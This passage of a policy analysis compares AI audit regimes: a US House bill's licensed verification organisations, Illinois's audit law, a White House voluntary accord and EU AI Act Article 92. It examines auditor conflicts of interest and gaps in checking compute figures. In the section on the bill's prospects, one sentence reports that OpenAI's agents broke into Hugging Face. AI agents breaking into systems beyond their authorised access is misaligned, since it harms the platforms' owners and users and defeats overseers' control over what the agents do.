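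This rule gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to report too many. Rating agencies seem to have protected themselves after Dodd-Frank by rating more pessimistically. An IVO could similarly list every conceivable weakness in each report, which would make the serious warnings harder to notice. The standard is also hard to apply, because the bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest experts could disagree widely about both.

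The threat of revocation would be less credible with only one or two IVOs, because developers that relied on them would have nobody else to hire. The SEC faced a similar problem in 2010, when it gave way to the rating agencies over prospectuses.

A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the plaintiff proved by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Its main legal risk would therefore be losing its licence. Dodd-Frank, by contrast, made rating agencies easier to sue. Immunity may be necessary to attract assessors, since liability for one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them.

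Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary could also require a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is close to a back-check. The wording seems to allow a different IVO to do it, but does not require one or say who would choose it. Unlike the system tested in Gujarat, the bill sets no minimum share of work to repeat, so the deterrent would depend on how often the Under Secretary used the power.

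None of this directly covers the compute figure. An IVO would judge whether safeguards were adequate at a company that already counted as a very large frontier developer. A false compute figure would not in itself be a failure of safeguards, so an IVO that missed one would not clearly lose its licence. The bill therefore applies its heaviest sanction to a judgement that may take years to test. It provides no outside check on the compute figure, which determines who is covered and which a second auditor could test within months.

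### The bill's prospects

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. LegiScan's legislation-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the Democratic sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing in August for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. He made the request after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

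House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the new majority as eager to investigate AI companies, but says the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

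The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the federal bill's leading Democratic sponsor, says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning third-party audits, and names Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it targets. If Congress passed the bill in that form before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million but less than $1 billion of AI spending over three years would then not be required to have an audit.

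To avoid duplication, the Illinois law lets state officials designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter requirements, including independent audits. A developer can then comply with that federal law instead.

### Rewards other than the fee

Both texts forbid the developer and the compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but neither defines "financial interest". The term surely covers shares, but whether it covers a consulting contract is less clear. It probably doesn't cover an auditor's hope of being hired again next year, since every auditor paid by its client has that hope.

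Repeat business can reward leniency even when each year's fee is fixed. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year whatever it finds. If the developer rehires a lenient auditor nine years out of ten, the auditor can expect

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9

more fees. If the developer rehires a strict auditor only half the time, that auditor can expect one. Ignoring interest, leniency is worth $8 million, though no single payment depends on a result. Bolton and colleagues raised the same difficulty about paying rating agencies in advance. Neither the Illinois law nor the bill limits how long an auditor may serve, restricts when a developer may replace one, or requires the developer to explain a change.

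Access can work like a fee, so an auditor that charged nothing could still have a good deal to lose by displeasing the developer. An organisation that studies AI safety may value early access to an unreleased model more than money, because it allows research that others cannot do. The Illinois General Assembly gave access rights only to the auditor that the developer retains, so an organisation that loses the appointment also loses those rights.

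Individual auditors may also hope for a job at the company they audit, where the pay may be much higher. Neither text imposes a waiting period before an auditor can join a developer. Both require the audit report to name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest, so a reader could later find out whether one of them had joined the developer, but it would be harder to find out that someone had hoped for an offer and never received one.

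Shared investors are another gap. If the same fund owned a tenth of a developer and a tenth of its auditor, neither company would have a stake in the other, but the fund would gain from a favourable report. The EU addressed a related problem by limiting shareholdings in competing rating agencies.

### The White House accord

Until the Illinois audits begin, American developers mostly set the terms of outside assessment themselves. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

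The accord asks developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to test whether their safety controls work, and to have an independent board committee oversee the findings. According to *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune (Desai, 2026), the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

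Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments of this kind and is accredited to do so. The article recommends minimum qualifications, outside quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation, all of which would give Schellman an advantage over competitors that lack them. This interest may have influenced the choice of remedies, but the description of what the accord leaves undefined does not depend on it. The article does not propose that anyone other than the developer choose or pay the assessor, a change that would threaten the business of every firm in the market.

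Some of the recommendations would go against an assessment firm's own interests. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships with a developer before they start work, and doubts the objectivity of a firm that assesses controls it helped to design. Rating agencies had a similar problem when they rated securities that bankers had designed using the agencies' own software.

Desai also warns that a developer can hire an evaluator for a narrow set of tests, receive a favourable report, and let customers mistake it for a general endorsement. A developer could easily narrow a compute audit in this way. An auditor hired only to multiply chips, time and utilisation for the 70 days that led to the final model would correctly certify 0.97 × 10^26 operations, but the report would leave out the five discarded days. Desai recommends that every report state what the assessor examined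 and what it left out, much as Casper and colleagues recommend for compute figures.

The accord is voluntary, so a developer and its assessor agree by contract on most of the terms that the Illinois law will set, including the fee, the scope and whether the assessor may publish an unfavourable finding. A contract could be stricter than the law on each point, but the developer negotiates it and can look for another assessor if it dislikes the terms.

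### The European power to appoint experts

In the European Union, the regulator can choose who evaluates a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the information it has obtained from the provider is not enough to establish compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint experts to do the evaluation, so the provider cannot pick a lenient expert or replace a strict one. The experts must be independent of companies that provide AI systems or models. The Commission can also require access to the model, including its source code.

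The Commission can also use this power to check the compute figure. Providers of general-purpose models, whether above or below the 10^25 threshold, must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used for training, and must give it to the AI Office on request. The Commission could therefore send an expert to check a provider that reported 0.99 × 10^25, whereas the Illinois law provides for an auditor only once a developer exceeds that law's threshold.

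The European power is discretionary, however, so no provider is certain to be inspected in any given year. An expert would also have to work with the Commission's guidelines, including the 30% margin. Providers of free and open-source models have to keep the technical documentation only if their models pose systemic risk. A compute figure just under the threshold therefore exempts them from both the extra duties and keeping the records an expert would use to check that figure.
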